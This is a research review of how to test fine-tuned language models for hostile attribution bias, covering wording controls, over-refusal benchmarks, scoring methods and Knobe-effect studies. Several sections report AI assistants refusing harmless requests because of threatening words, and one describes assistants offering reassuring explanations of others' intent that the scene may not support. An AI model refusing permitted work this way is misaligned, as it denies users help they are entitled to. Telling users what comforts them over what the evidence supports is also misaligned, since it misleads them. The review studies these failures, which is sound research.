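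Swapping the actor and the victim keeps every word and changes only the order:

- Jonas bumped into Erik, and the coffee spilled over both of them.
- Erik bumped into Jonas, and the coffee spilled over both of them.

The question each time is whether Jonas meant any harm. A model that keeps track of who did what should suspect Jonas more when he bumped into Erik than when Erik bumped into him. An association that ignores word order cannot produce this difference, but a rule of blaming whoever is named first can. Adding a version that begins "It was Erik that Jonas bumped into" would expose such a rule.

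The swap can also detect stereotypes if the characters have group labels instead of names. If a model attributes malice to a prison guard both when the guard bumps into a prisoner and when the prisoner bumps into the guard, it has probably learned to associate guards with malice. A general tendency to attribute malice would also affect its judgments of the prisoner. Sagar and Schofield varied the actor's race for the same purpose.

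### Changing the answers

Even a well-controlled scene can give a misleading result if the model prefers one of the answers for an unrelated reason. A basic check is to present the options in both orders:

- A: He did it to attack her. B: It was an accident.
- A: It was an accident. B: He did it to attack her.

Suppose the model chooses the hostile answer 80% of the time when it is option A and 60% when it is option B. In log-odds, these are 1.39 and 0.41. If the model adds a fixed bonus to option A, averaging the two log-odds cancels the bonus and gives 0.90, which is a hostile rate of 71%.

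Changing the order of the answers does not remove the word "attack", so a further version can offer "He meant it" and "He did not mean it" instead. If hostile answers then fall to the parent model's rate, fine-tuning has probably made the model favour threat words in its answers. If they do not fall, that explanation is wrong, but a lower threshold, a hostile persona and reporting bias all remain possible, because each can change the model's judgement whatever words the answers use. Only other kinds of question, or measurements inside the model, can distinguish these three explanations.

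### Harmless requests that models refuse

No published study appears to have used scenes with this full set of controls to test a model fine-tuned on hostile text. The best-documented case of fine-tuned models mistaking words for intent is the refusal of harmless requests. Some assistants fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests also refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, which only means stopping a program.

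XSTest was the first widely used test of this problem. It has 250 safe prompts (25 for each of ten types) and 200 unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues made the unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe prompts show which models avoid false refusals only by answering everything. Three of the researchers read the answers and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes answers that refuse and then help anyway.

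These were the results for the models of 2023:

| Model | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

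Signal detection theory separates how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones (d′) from how readily it refuses (the criterion, which is lower when the model refuses more readily). If full refusals of unsafe requests count as hits and full refusals of safe requests as false alarms, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the results in the table give Llama 2 a d′ of 2.9 with its system prompt and 3.0 without it, and a criterion of −1.1 with the prompt and −0.4 without it. The system prompt barely affected how well the model told the requests apart, and mainly made it readier to refuse.

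Llama 2's individual answers suggest that the wording of prompts set off its refusals, although these totals alone would also fit a model that understands requests but is too suspicious of users. With its system prompt, the model fully refused 96% of the prompts that put a threatening act in a safe context, such as building a weapon in the game Minecraft, but only 12% of questions about public figures and institutions. For figures of speech, 68% of its answers were partial refusals. When asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, it declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. The model could evidently work out the right meaning but still refused because of the wording, a problem that a comprehension test would not have revealed.

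Röttger and colleagues attribute these failures to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models learned to react to particular words. They suggest this happened because words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests during fine-tuning. XSTest alone cannot prove this explanation, because it has no plain harmless requests for comparison. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that control the training, such as the one that tied refusals to single words like "kill".

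The form of the training replies matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* also fine-tuned pre-trained models on a mix of ordinary instructions and harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful ones. When those replies opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they gave only the reason, it answered 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Reasons that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than vague ones about "this kind of behavior", with 80% of safe prompts answered compared with 66%. The requests contained the same threat words throughout, so the words in the training data do not alone determine how strongly a model reacts to them. Hostile fine-tuning may work the same way. Replies that repeat a stock accusation would then be more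 likely to teach a model to react to particular words than replies that argue from the details of each scene.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, researchers also measured how closely a request's wording must match the training examples for a model to refuse it. They took harmful requests from the training data and removed only the harmful parts. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally and securely. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests before safety fine-tuning and 71% after it, even though harmless examples carried most of the weight in training. When the researchers reworded the requests increasingly loosely, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

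Wording was only part of the cause, however. In a related comparison, a model fine-tuned with general instructions as the harmless examples refused 96% of school maths problems. When the harmless examples instead reused the wording of the harmful ones, the model refused only 1% of the maths problems but still refused 59% of a difficult set of harmless requests. Fine-tuning can evidently produce a general habit of refusing as well as a reaction to particular wording, so a study of hostile fine-tuning would need neutral scenes to tell the two apart.

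### False refusal in 2025 and 2026

Newer assistants rarely fail the original test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026. Jordan counted a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both identified it. Refusal rates on XSTest's safe prompts ranged from 0.4%, for models including Claude Opus 5, to 2.8% for GPT-5 mini. On FalseReject, a newer set of 1,187 harmless prompts designed to be harder, they ranged from 15.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

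The low rates show that fine-tuned models can avoid being misled by an obvious double meaning. They are weaker evidence that developers have solved the underlying problem, because XSTest has been public since 2023 and developers could have trained models on its prompts or similar ones. The experiments published in 2026 also show that a newly fine-tuned model can still easily learn word triggers. The scenes in published hostility questionnaires have been public even longer, so a study of hostile attribution should include newly written scenes.

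High refusal rates are hard to interpret too, since a model can refuse because of the topic rather than particular words. *RefusalBench* (2026) contains biology research prompts, including 12 harmless ones that the researchers gave to each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the harmless prompts in the baseline condition, while Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% of all the prompts. A difference that large probably reflects how cautious each company wants its models to be about biology. A prompt's framing can matter just as much. Amazon Nova Pro also refused fewer than 1% in the baseline condition, but 87% under another framing.

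Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. In Jordan's test, a filter stopped 17.4% of the prompts in one difficult set of harmless prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Anyone who tests violent scenes through a company's online service has to record the filter's blocks separately, or they will mistake the filter's sensitivity to words for the model's.

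### How far a request resembles a social scene

A harmless request and an ambiguous scene both require a reader to infer what someone wants from a few words, and threatening vocabulary can lead to the wrong inference in either. With a request, the model decides whether to help the user, who is the person under suspicion, whereas with a scene it judges what one person meant by an act that affected another.

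In Crick and Dodge's model of social information processing, refusing is part of choosing a response, which is a separate step from interpreting intent. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of suspicion, just as retaliation is weak evidence that a child saw malice. A language model may refuse because it suspects the user, because it cannot rule out misuse by someone else, or because it learned to decline a topic whatever the user wants. Researchers could test the connection by asking the same model what a user asking about a Python process probably wants. If the model refuses the request but describes the user as a programmer with a frozen program, the refusal did not come from a hostile reading.

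Requests also lack much of what makes a scene ambiguous. XSTest prompts are single questions with no bad outcome, no relationship between the people and no history. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It marks the words likely to cause a refusal in 580 single prompts of 12 types. A companion test places requests in scenarios that develop over several turns of conversation, so a model has to use earlier information to interpret a later request, much as a reader uses an intent cue to interpret an act.

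Stock refusals are also unusually uniform, which probably makes them easy for a model to associate with particular words. Hostile text varies more and may describe motives at length, so fine-tuning on it may create fewer word triggers.

### Choosing how to score the answers

Forced choices, ratings and written explanations can give different results even in people. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed students' answers. On ambiguous scenes, human raters' hostility scores for the written answers correlated 0.59 with the students' own ratings of intent. The correlation was only 0.34 on accidental scenes and 0.30 on intentional ones.

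Disagreement between a model's explanations, choices and ratings can be informative. If only the written explanations become more hostile after fine-tuning, the likely cause is a change in vocabulary. If only the choices change, the model may have acquired a bias toward one option, or it may judge people more harshly while still writing politely. Ratings can hide a real change because a model may give nearly every scene the middle score.

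Scoring by key phrases is unreliable. Röttger and colleagues tried counting an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I'm sorry". This misclassified GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster because it began with sympathy for the owner. In Jordan's data, the errors went in both directions. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5 it gave 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model refused more conversationally. Phrase matching made the difference between the two models nearly three times as large as the judges found.

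A more sophisticated scorer can still measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) discusses LlamaGuard-3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It will usually miss a needless refusal, because the refusal is safe text. A classifier of abusive language would be a similarly poor measure of hostile attribution. The sentence "She left me off the list so that I would feel unwanted" attributes malice without abusive language, while "The damn printer killed my report" is harsh but blames nobody.

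A language model used as the scorer may share the bias under study. A scorer with a hostile bias may read malice into a neutral explanation or treat a hostile one as ordinary. Its safety training may also interfere with scoring. In the XSTest study, GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the Mistral answers because their content was so harmful. At a minimum, the scorer should be unrelated to the fine-tuned model and should not be told which model wrote an answer, and people should check a sample of its scores.

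### Fine-tuned models as scorers of the hostility questionnaire

Lyu and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the trained raters of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire. In their data, 85 adults with traumatic brain injury and 85 healthy adults had responded to all 15 scenes. They fine-tuned two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the much smaller Flan-T5-Large, on half of the participants' answers and the human scores for them. They then compared the models' scores for the other 86 participants with the average of two human raters' scores.

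These are the correlations for the hostility of the written explanations:

| Scorer | Brain injury study | Separate student sample |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.93 | above 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, before this fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Flan-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 0.87 | above 0.75 |
| Flan-T5-Large, before this fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.28 |

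In the first study, the fine-tuned models agreed with the human average about as well as the raters agreed with each other. They also reproduced the study's main finding, that people with brain injuries gave more hostile explanations. On ambiguous scenes, the human raters scored the two groups 1.97 and 1.69 on average, and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo scored them 1.98 and 1.68.

The drop in the student sample matters more for research on models. A different team had scored those answers, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that differences in rater training or in the participants reduced the agreement. The models had apparently learned some habits of one group of raters along with the general scoring rules. A hostile language model's answers may differ from the training answers even more than the students' did, because they may be longer, more fluent and full of threat words that people seldom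 use to explain a missed greeting.

High correlations would not rule out a serious error in such a study. A scorer that rated every answer one point higher than the human raters did would correlate perfectly with them, but it would make any model look more hostile than people. The close match between the group averages is evidence against such an error in the brain injury data, but not in answers of a new kind. Researchers should therefore also apply the wording controls to the scorer. If it gives "He killed the mood without meaning to" a higher hostility score than "He left early so that I would be embarrassed", it is scoring vocabulary rather than the intent attributed to him.

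### Measuring associations apart from judgements

The controls above are meant to remove the influence of word associations from judgements about scenes. Another approach is to measure the associations separately and check whether they change with the judgements. Psychologists measure people's associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone sorts words when two categories share a key. People who sort faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant" are thought to associate flowers with pleasantness.

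*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a version of the test that Bai and colleagues had developed for language models. For example, the model receives a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and must assign each word to Ben or Julia. The score is the share of career words given to Ben plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. A model that gave Ben three of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words would score 0.14. Bai and colleagues had found clear stereotypes on this test in models that showed little bias when asked directly, so associations and explicit judgements can differ in models as they do in people.

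Apsel and Jones ran the test on 15 stereotypes, with and without letting the models reason before answering. Reasoning lowered the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18, but hardly changed the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. OpenAI's o3, which reasons by default, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. These two models may differ in other ways too.

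A second experiment used neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause" often appears with damage or illness, and "restore" with peace or health. Reasoning did not reduce these associations. If reasoning generally replaced association with considered judgement, it should have affected these associations too. More likely, some models, given time to reason, recognise a social stereotype and avoid it, as they were trained to do. The test would then measure what a model is willing to answer as well as what it associates.

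A study of hostile fine-tuning could include a similar test. The list might mix words for malice, such as "spite" and "sabotage", with words for mishaps, such as "slip" and "mix-up", and the model would label each word "stranger" or "friend". If fine-tuning strengthened the link between strangers and malice but did not change how the model judged strangers in carefully worded scenes, it would have changed only associations. If the judgements changed but the link did not, this association could not explain the change. The test would miss a model that had come to associate malice with everyone, because the model has to choose one of the two labels for every word.

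If a model's word associations and its judgements of intent both changed, that would not show whether the associations had caused the judgements. To find out, researchers could fine-tune a copy of the parent model only on word lists that pair strangers with malice, with no scenes or motives, and then test it on the ambiguous scenes.

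## How ordinary assistant models read ambiguous scenes and harmful outcomes

If a fine-tuned model gives hostile explanations for a quarter of ambiguous scenes, the figure means little until we know how often its parent model does the same. The parent will usually be an ordinary assistant, and assistants already have habits of their own when they explain what other people do. No one seems to have measured these habits with a validated hostility questionnaire and controls for wording. Other experiments do indicate how often assistants suggest unfriendly motives, how readily they settle on one explanation, and how much a harmful outcome affects their judgement of intent. (*Talent or Luck?*, by Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), uses the term "attribution bias" for something else, namely whether models put success and failure down to ability, effort, difficulty or luck.)

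### Explaining what someone else did

In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a baseline. They tested eight assistant models on MentalLoom, a set of 604 short scenes. Each scene is a first-person account, usually of 25 to 50 words, in which another person does something that could be friendly or unfriendly. In one, Alex offers the narrator a concert ticket for Saturday, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. In another, Sarah tells the narrator in a flat voice to be proud of an achievement, then turns back to her drink. Two language models each wrote a version of every scene, and a third chose between the versions using rules that two psychologists had helped develop.

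Every model received each scene in three versions. One gave the scene alone, and in the other two the narrator first mentioned symptoms of either depression or social anxiety. The event itself stayed the same. The model was asked to list as many plausible explanations of the other person's behaviour as it could. A separate model labelled each explanation, and its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample of the answers.

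These are the percentages for all eight models together:

| Explanations | No disclosure | Depression | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative in any way | 30.5 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| Positive overall | 17.6 | 16.9 | 18.4 |
| Negative towards the narrator | 9.7 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Positive towards the narrator | 18.2 | 20.7 | 21.3 |

Without a disclosure, about half of the explanations were neutral, and more were negative than positive. But explanations about the other person's attitude to the narrator were positive almost twice as often as negative.

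Models varied widely around these averages. Of the explanations Microsoft's Phi-4 gave, 4.9% were negative towards the narrator, compared with 16.7% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave slightly more negative explanations than positive ones. A hostile version of Phi-4 could therefore give three times as many negative explanations as the original and still give fewer than an ordinary Llama.

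### Negative explanations and hostile ones

In MentalLoom, the negative label covers distress, hostility, unfavourable opinions and adverse circumstances, no matter whom they affect, so a negative explanation is often not hostile. "She felt overwhelmed" counts as negative, although it excuses her. "She was stressed but wanted to help you" is also negative, because the negative part takes precedence. In the second set of labels, which covers attitudes towards the narrator, "She felt overwhelmed" is neutral and "She resented you" is negative.

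When the narrator mentioned depression, negative explanations became more common in all eight models, rising by eight percentage points on average. But explanations that were negative towards the narrator became slightly rarer overall, falling in five models and rising in three, by 1.5 points at most. This suggests that the models had not become more suspicious of the other person, since that should have made these explanations more common too. The extra negative explanations must mostly have been about tired, worried or overwhelmed people, or difficult circumstances.

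Even the label "negative towards the narrator" covers more than hostile intent. It would apply to an explanation that Sarah spoke flatly to spoil the moment, but also to one that she thinks little of the narrator's achievement, even if she doesn't want to hurt anyone. Nearly every hostile explanation would receive this label, so 9.7% is roughly an upper limit on how often these models suggested hostile intent.

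The instructions also make the figure hard to compare with a human score. Fong and colleagues selected only scenes with a natural negative reading and asked for as many explanations as possible, so a thorough answer should include an unfriendly one. Two equally suspicious models can also score differently, because one unfriendly explanation counts as 20% in a list of five but 10% in a list of ten. People who take the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, however, have to commit to an answer.

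MentalLoom comes closer to this in later turns of the conversation. The narrator asks about the same event three more times and finally says that they need a clear answer. In the condition without a disclosure, the share of explanations that the models presented as mere possibilities fell from 94% at first to 61% at the end. Explanations that were negative towards the narrator fell to 6.6%, and positive ones rose to 37.4%. Fong and colleagues combined direction and confidence in a single score for each answer:

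score = (1/N) Σ vᵢcᵢ

Here N is the number of explanations, and v is −1, 0 or 1 for a negative, neutral or positive attitude to the narrator. The weight c is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for a possible, likely or highly certain explanation. The average score, as a percentage, rose from +3.8 to +17.7, although the narrator had given no new evidence about the event.

When pressed to commit to an answer, ordinary assistants moved towards kind explanations. They also comforted the narrator in 66% of their last answers, compared with almost none of their first. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a repeated question as a sign that the user is unhappy with uncertainty. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), which analyses how four assistants judge everyday conflicts, gives a typical reassurance: "They didn't mean to hurt or disappoint you". That sentence is a judgement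 of intent, but a model may write it because it comforts the user rather than because the scene supports it. A tendency towards kind explanations would also fit Wu and Shi's finding that a model underrated a whistleblowing doctor's wish to harm a colleague.

Because of this habit, hostile answers could have another explanation. Fine-tuning on hostile text might simply stop a model from comforting people. The model would then give a larger share of unfriendly explanations than its parent, even if it needed as much evidence as before to infer malice. Researchers could test this with scenes about two strangers, told by an uninvolved narrator, so that there is nobody to comfort. If the parent and the fine-tuned model differ only when the user is the injured party, lost reassurance is the better explanation.

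### What words of distress can do

The rise in negative explanations after a depression disclosure has at least two possible causes. The model may use the disclosure as information. A friend who knows that the narrator is depressed may be worried or unsure what to say, and an explanation that mentions the worry counts as negative. Another possible cause is lexical association. The disclosures contain phrases about feeling low, sleeping badly and being drained, which could by themselves make related words more likely in whatever the model writes next.

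MentalLoom has no condition that separates interpreting a scene from associating words. One control would keep the words but make them irrelevant, for example by having the narrator mention a novel whose hero feels low and drained. If negative explanations rose as much as they did after a real disclosure, association would be enough to explain the result. A second control would add a neutral passage of the same length, because extra text can change answers whatever it contains.

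*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) shows why the neutral passage matters. The researchers placed about 100 words of anxious text before questions that had no answer. In one, a grandfather and grandson were trying to book a cab by phone, and the model had to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The only unbiased response was that nobody could tell. Across six models, the anxious text raised the log-odds of a biased answer by 0.62 compared with no text, which nearly doubles the odds. Neutral text about some fact raised the log-odds by 0.71.

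The content of the text may still have played a part. The more anxious a model's answers to a psychiatric questionnaire became after a given text, the more biased its other answers tended to be. But neutral text had just as strong an effect as anxious text, and the researchers would have attributed that effect to anxiety if they had compared anxious text only with no text.

A later experiment comes closer to the pattern that defines hostile attribution bias. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing disgust in the model Qwen3 made it condemn acts more strongly, though it still condemned the more harmful ones most. A lower threshold for condemnation would produce this pattern. However, the experiment measured judgements of wrongness rather than intent, and a person can condemn an accident as careless without thinking that anyone meant it.

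### Settling on one reading too early

Assistants are less likely to leave an ambiguous situation open when nobody asks them to list possible interpretations. In March 2025, Yuan, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 questions about romance, teachers, work and friendship (*What Did They Mean?*, 2026). One question was what it meant that a date had laughed all evening but said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Gemini's answer treated the laughter as a strong sign of interest. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the ambiguity open.

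That figure depends on a strict definition. To count as open, an answer had to acknowledge the uncertainty, avoid settling on one interpretation and give no advice that assumed one. The other 63 answers all gave advice that assumed an interpretation, but only 29 of the 72 answers settled on one. An answer that offered several explanations and then recommended a friendly talk might fail the test, although many people would think it sensible. One researcher coded all the answers, so it is unknown how often a second coder would have agreed. The models are also well over a year old, so the exact share is weak evidence about current ones.

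Answers that settle on one reading too early are not necessarily hostile. One answer took the date's laughter as a sign of interest, and in another case Claude told a student worried about a teacher's low opinion that they were probably reading too much into it. The viewpoint of the question affected whether answers built on the narrator's suggestion or replaced it. When narrators described their own situation, 36% of answers built the suggestion into a fuller story, compared with 19% when an outsider described it. Answers that replaced the suggestion with an equally confident alternative were more common when an outsider described the situation (17% against 8%).

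If a narrator wonders aloud whether a cold supervisor is punishing them, a model may agree even if it would not have suggested punishment on its own. In a hostility test, this agreement would look like suspicion. The scenes should therefore leave out the narrator's guesses, and the parent and fine-tuned models should be given each scene from the same viewpoint.

### The Knobe effect in people

So far the outcomes have been awkward or disappointing. A seriously harmful outcome can affect judgements of intent in another way, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe described in 2003. In his scene, reproduced in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment.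 About 80% of adults say the chairman intended the harm, according to *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions*. If the programme helps the environment instead, and the chairman cares just as little, only about 20% say he intended the help. Psychologists call this asymmetry the Knobe effect.

The chairman's case differs from hostile attribution bias because the scene leaves little doubt about what he knew or wanted. Readers have to decide whether a result he foresaw and ignored counts as intentional. A high rating may mean they think he was reckless, not that he wanted to harm anyone. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, describe such characters as clear examples of negligence. On a 0-to-7 scale, the 172 people in their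 experiment rated harmful side effects as more intentional (5.23) than helpful ones (2.82). Among those who judged harmful side effects, slower responders tended to give lower ratings.

The effect matters here because a bad outcome can make an act seem more intentional even when the actor's state of mind stays the same. Every scene in a hostility questionnaire ends badly, so a model that judged by outcomes, as young children do, could score high without being especially suspicious of people.

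Psychologists disagree about why people judge harmful side effects to be more intentional than helpful ones. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, found that stronger negative emotion went with higher intentionality ratings for harmful side effects. Ratings for helpful side effects did not vary with emotion, but were lower when people thought the behaviour was rare. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* instead concludes that feelings do not account for the influence of morality on these judgements. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* finds that children show the asymmetry for non-moral side effects. Finding the same asymmetry in a language model would therefore not show what causes it.

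### The same effect after assistant training

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests whether fine-tuning a model as an assistant gives it the Knobe effect. It uses 80 scenarios from Ngo and colleagues, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

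The researchers ran each scenario 283 times on each model, to match the number of people in one of Ngo and colleagues' experiments. They averaged the ratings over the 40 scenarios of each kind and over all the runs, and measured the effect as the difference:

Δ = μ(harmful) − μ(helpful)

A positive Δ means that the model rates harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. These are the results for pre-trained models and the assistants that developers made from them:

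| Model | Pre-trained: harmful | Pre-trained: helpful | Pre-trained: Δ | Assistant: harmful | Assistant: helpful | Assistant: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Two smaller models changed in the same way, with gaps that started just below zero and rose to 1.70 and 3.08 after fine-tuning. For comparison, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios in an earlier experiment gave averages of 7.62 and 4.47, a gap of 3.15. The two larger Gemma assistants had wider gaps than the human raters, while the Llama and Mistral assistants had gaps about half the size of the human one.

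Many runs make these averages precise but not representative. Repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like 283 people answering. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-3.5 took a survey based on Knobe's scene. Every run gave the chairman the maximum blame for the harm, and 99.2% gave him the maximum praise for the help. More runs would have revealed nothing new about the model, and researchers would need to test other stories to find out whether the gap holds for them too.

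Still, the gap grew in all six models, which came from three developers. Ordinary assistant training, with no hostile text, evidently changed how these models rated intent in harmful and helpful scenes. The larger Gemma assistants already rated intent above 9.8 out of 10 for harmful side effects, so hostile fine-tuning could hardly raise those ratings. Milder scenes would leave more room for a change, and helpful scenes could show whether a hostile model infers bad motives behind good results.

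### What the ratings may have measured

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces a moral bias, but the same gap would result if assistant training had only taught a model to give high ratings whenever "harm" or "kill" appeared. In Ngo and colleagues' version of the company scene, the harmful and helpful stories differ by a single word, "harm" or "help". This keeps everything else constant, but the moral difference always comes with a difference in vocabulary.

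*CORDA* (2026), which tests models on moral dilemmas, supports this concern. It points out that safety training may teach a model to react to harmful content without teaching it to apply moral principles flexibly. But in its tests, models were more willing to follow a given rule when it required pulling a lever than when it required a more direct harmful act, so they were evidently sensitive to how harm was caused as well as to its presence.

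*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) provides more direct evidence that wording can outweigh meaning. In its experiment, small changes to moral scenarios greatly altered their meaning. People judged it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models' judgments of the two barely differed. The models also judged traps for rats to be immoral, as they did traps for cats. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are old and weak by current standards but closer in age to the models in the Knobe experiment than today's assistants are.

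The four-way comparison of wanting and not wanting to harm or help can be adapted to side effects. A company's plan might start or stop a river's pollution, or start or stop its cleanup. Stopping the cleanup is harmful and stopping the pollution is helpful, even though "pollution" is the more threatening word. If an assistant rates the two harmful side effects as more intentional than the two helpful ones, the gap can't be explained by a fixed amount added to the rating for particular words.

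Another part of the change may come from how the assistants use the scale. Fine-tuning also raised the ratings of helpful side effects in every model except the largest. Mistral's rating rose by 4.45 points for harmful side effects and by 2.84 for helpful ones. The assistant may have become more likely to call any foreseen result intentional, or it may tend to choose high numbers whatever they mean. Reversing the question, so that high numbers mean an accident, would distinguish between these explanations.

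Raimondi and colleagues used one fixed question format so that their results would be comparable with each other and with human ratings. That is reasonable in an experiment on people, but a model's answers can depend on the format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. Reversing a question once may not solve this problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, explains that in an ordinary yes-or-no question the verdict, the answer word and its printed position coincide, so one reversal cannot show which of them the model favours.

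### Whether pre-trained models were unbiased

The claim that fine-tuning caused the effect is based on the small gaps in the pre-trained models. But a gap near zero can mean either that a model judges both kinds of side effect alike or that it is not really judging them. A model that picked numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both, giving a gap of zero. The four pre-trained models in the table averaged between 3.55 and 5.59, with little difference between harmful and helpful scenes.

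Research on surveys makes the second possibility plausible. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models multiple-choice questions from a US government survey. Many answers depended on the order and labels of the options, with a strong preference for "A". After the researchers averaged over every order, the pre-trained models chose almost equally among the options, whatever the question. Assistant models' answers varied more from question to question. A flat set of ratings is therefore weak evidence of even-handedness, although rating intent is a different task and these results do not prove that the pre-trained models in the Knobe experiment answered at random.

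Scenes with obvious answers would show whether a pre-trained model can use the rating scale. If it rates a planned sabotage at 9 and a sudden fall at 1, its nearly equal ratings of harmful and helpful side effects are a real result. If it rates both the sabotage and the fall at about 5, its missing Knobe effect is not evidence for or against bias.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) conclude that fine-tuning models as chatbots probably causes biases in their answers to moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed these biases, but its pre-trained version did not. The biases included a preference for inaction and sensitivity to whether the question called for "yes" or "no".

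Fine-tuning may, however, bring out a tendency that a model acquired earlier. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo and T5, on both their own instruction data and each other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring and stereotyping. Models with the same pre-trained parent had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Yet some biases barely showed before fine-tuning. For example, on one measure of letting beliefs distort logic, which runs from −1 to 1, OLMo scored 0.00 and its assistant version scored 0.53.

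A model may therefore have learned the tendency in pre-training even if the gap before fine-tuning is small. Raimondi and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries latent in the pre-trained model. The experiment also suggests a way to study hostile fine-tuning. Researchers could train several different parent models on the same hostile text. If the resulting biases differed greatly, the text alone could not explain them.

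### Patching one layer

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for the place in the model where the gap arises. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adds to a running internal state. In activation patching, researchers copy some of this internal activity from one run into another and observe how the output changes. Here the procedure for each scenario was:

1. run the scenario through the pre-trained model and save its internal state at one layer;
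2. put that state into the assistant model at the same layer, in place of the assistant's own;
3. let the assistant's remaining layers finish the computation and give a rating.

The researchers repeated this for every layer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. They took this as evidence that the bias lies in a few middle-to-late layers and that changing a single layer can remove it.

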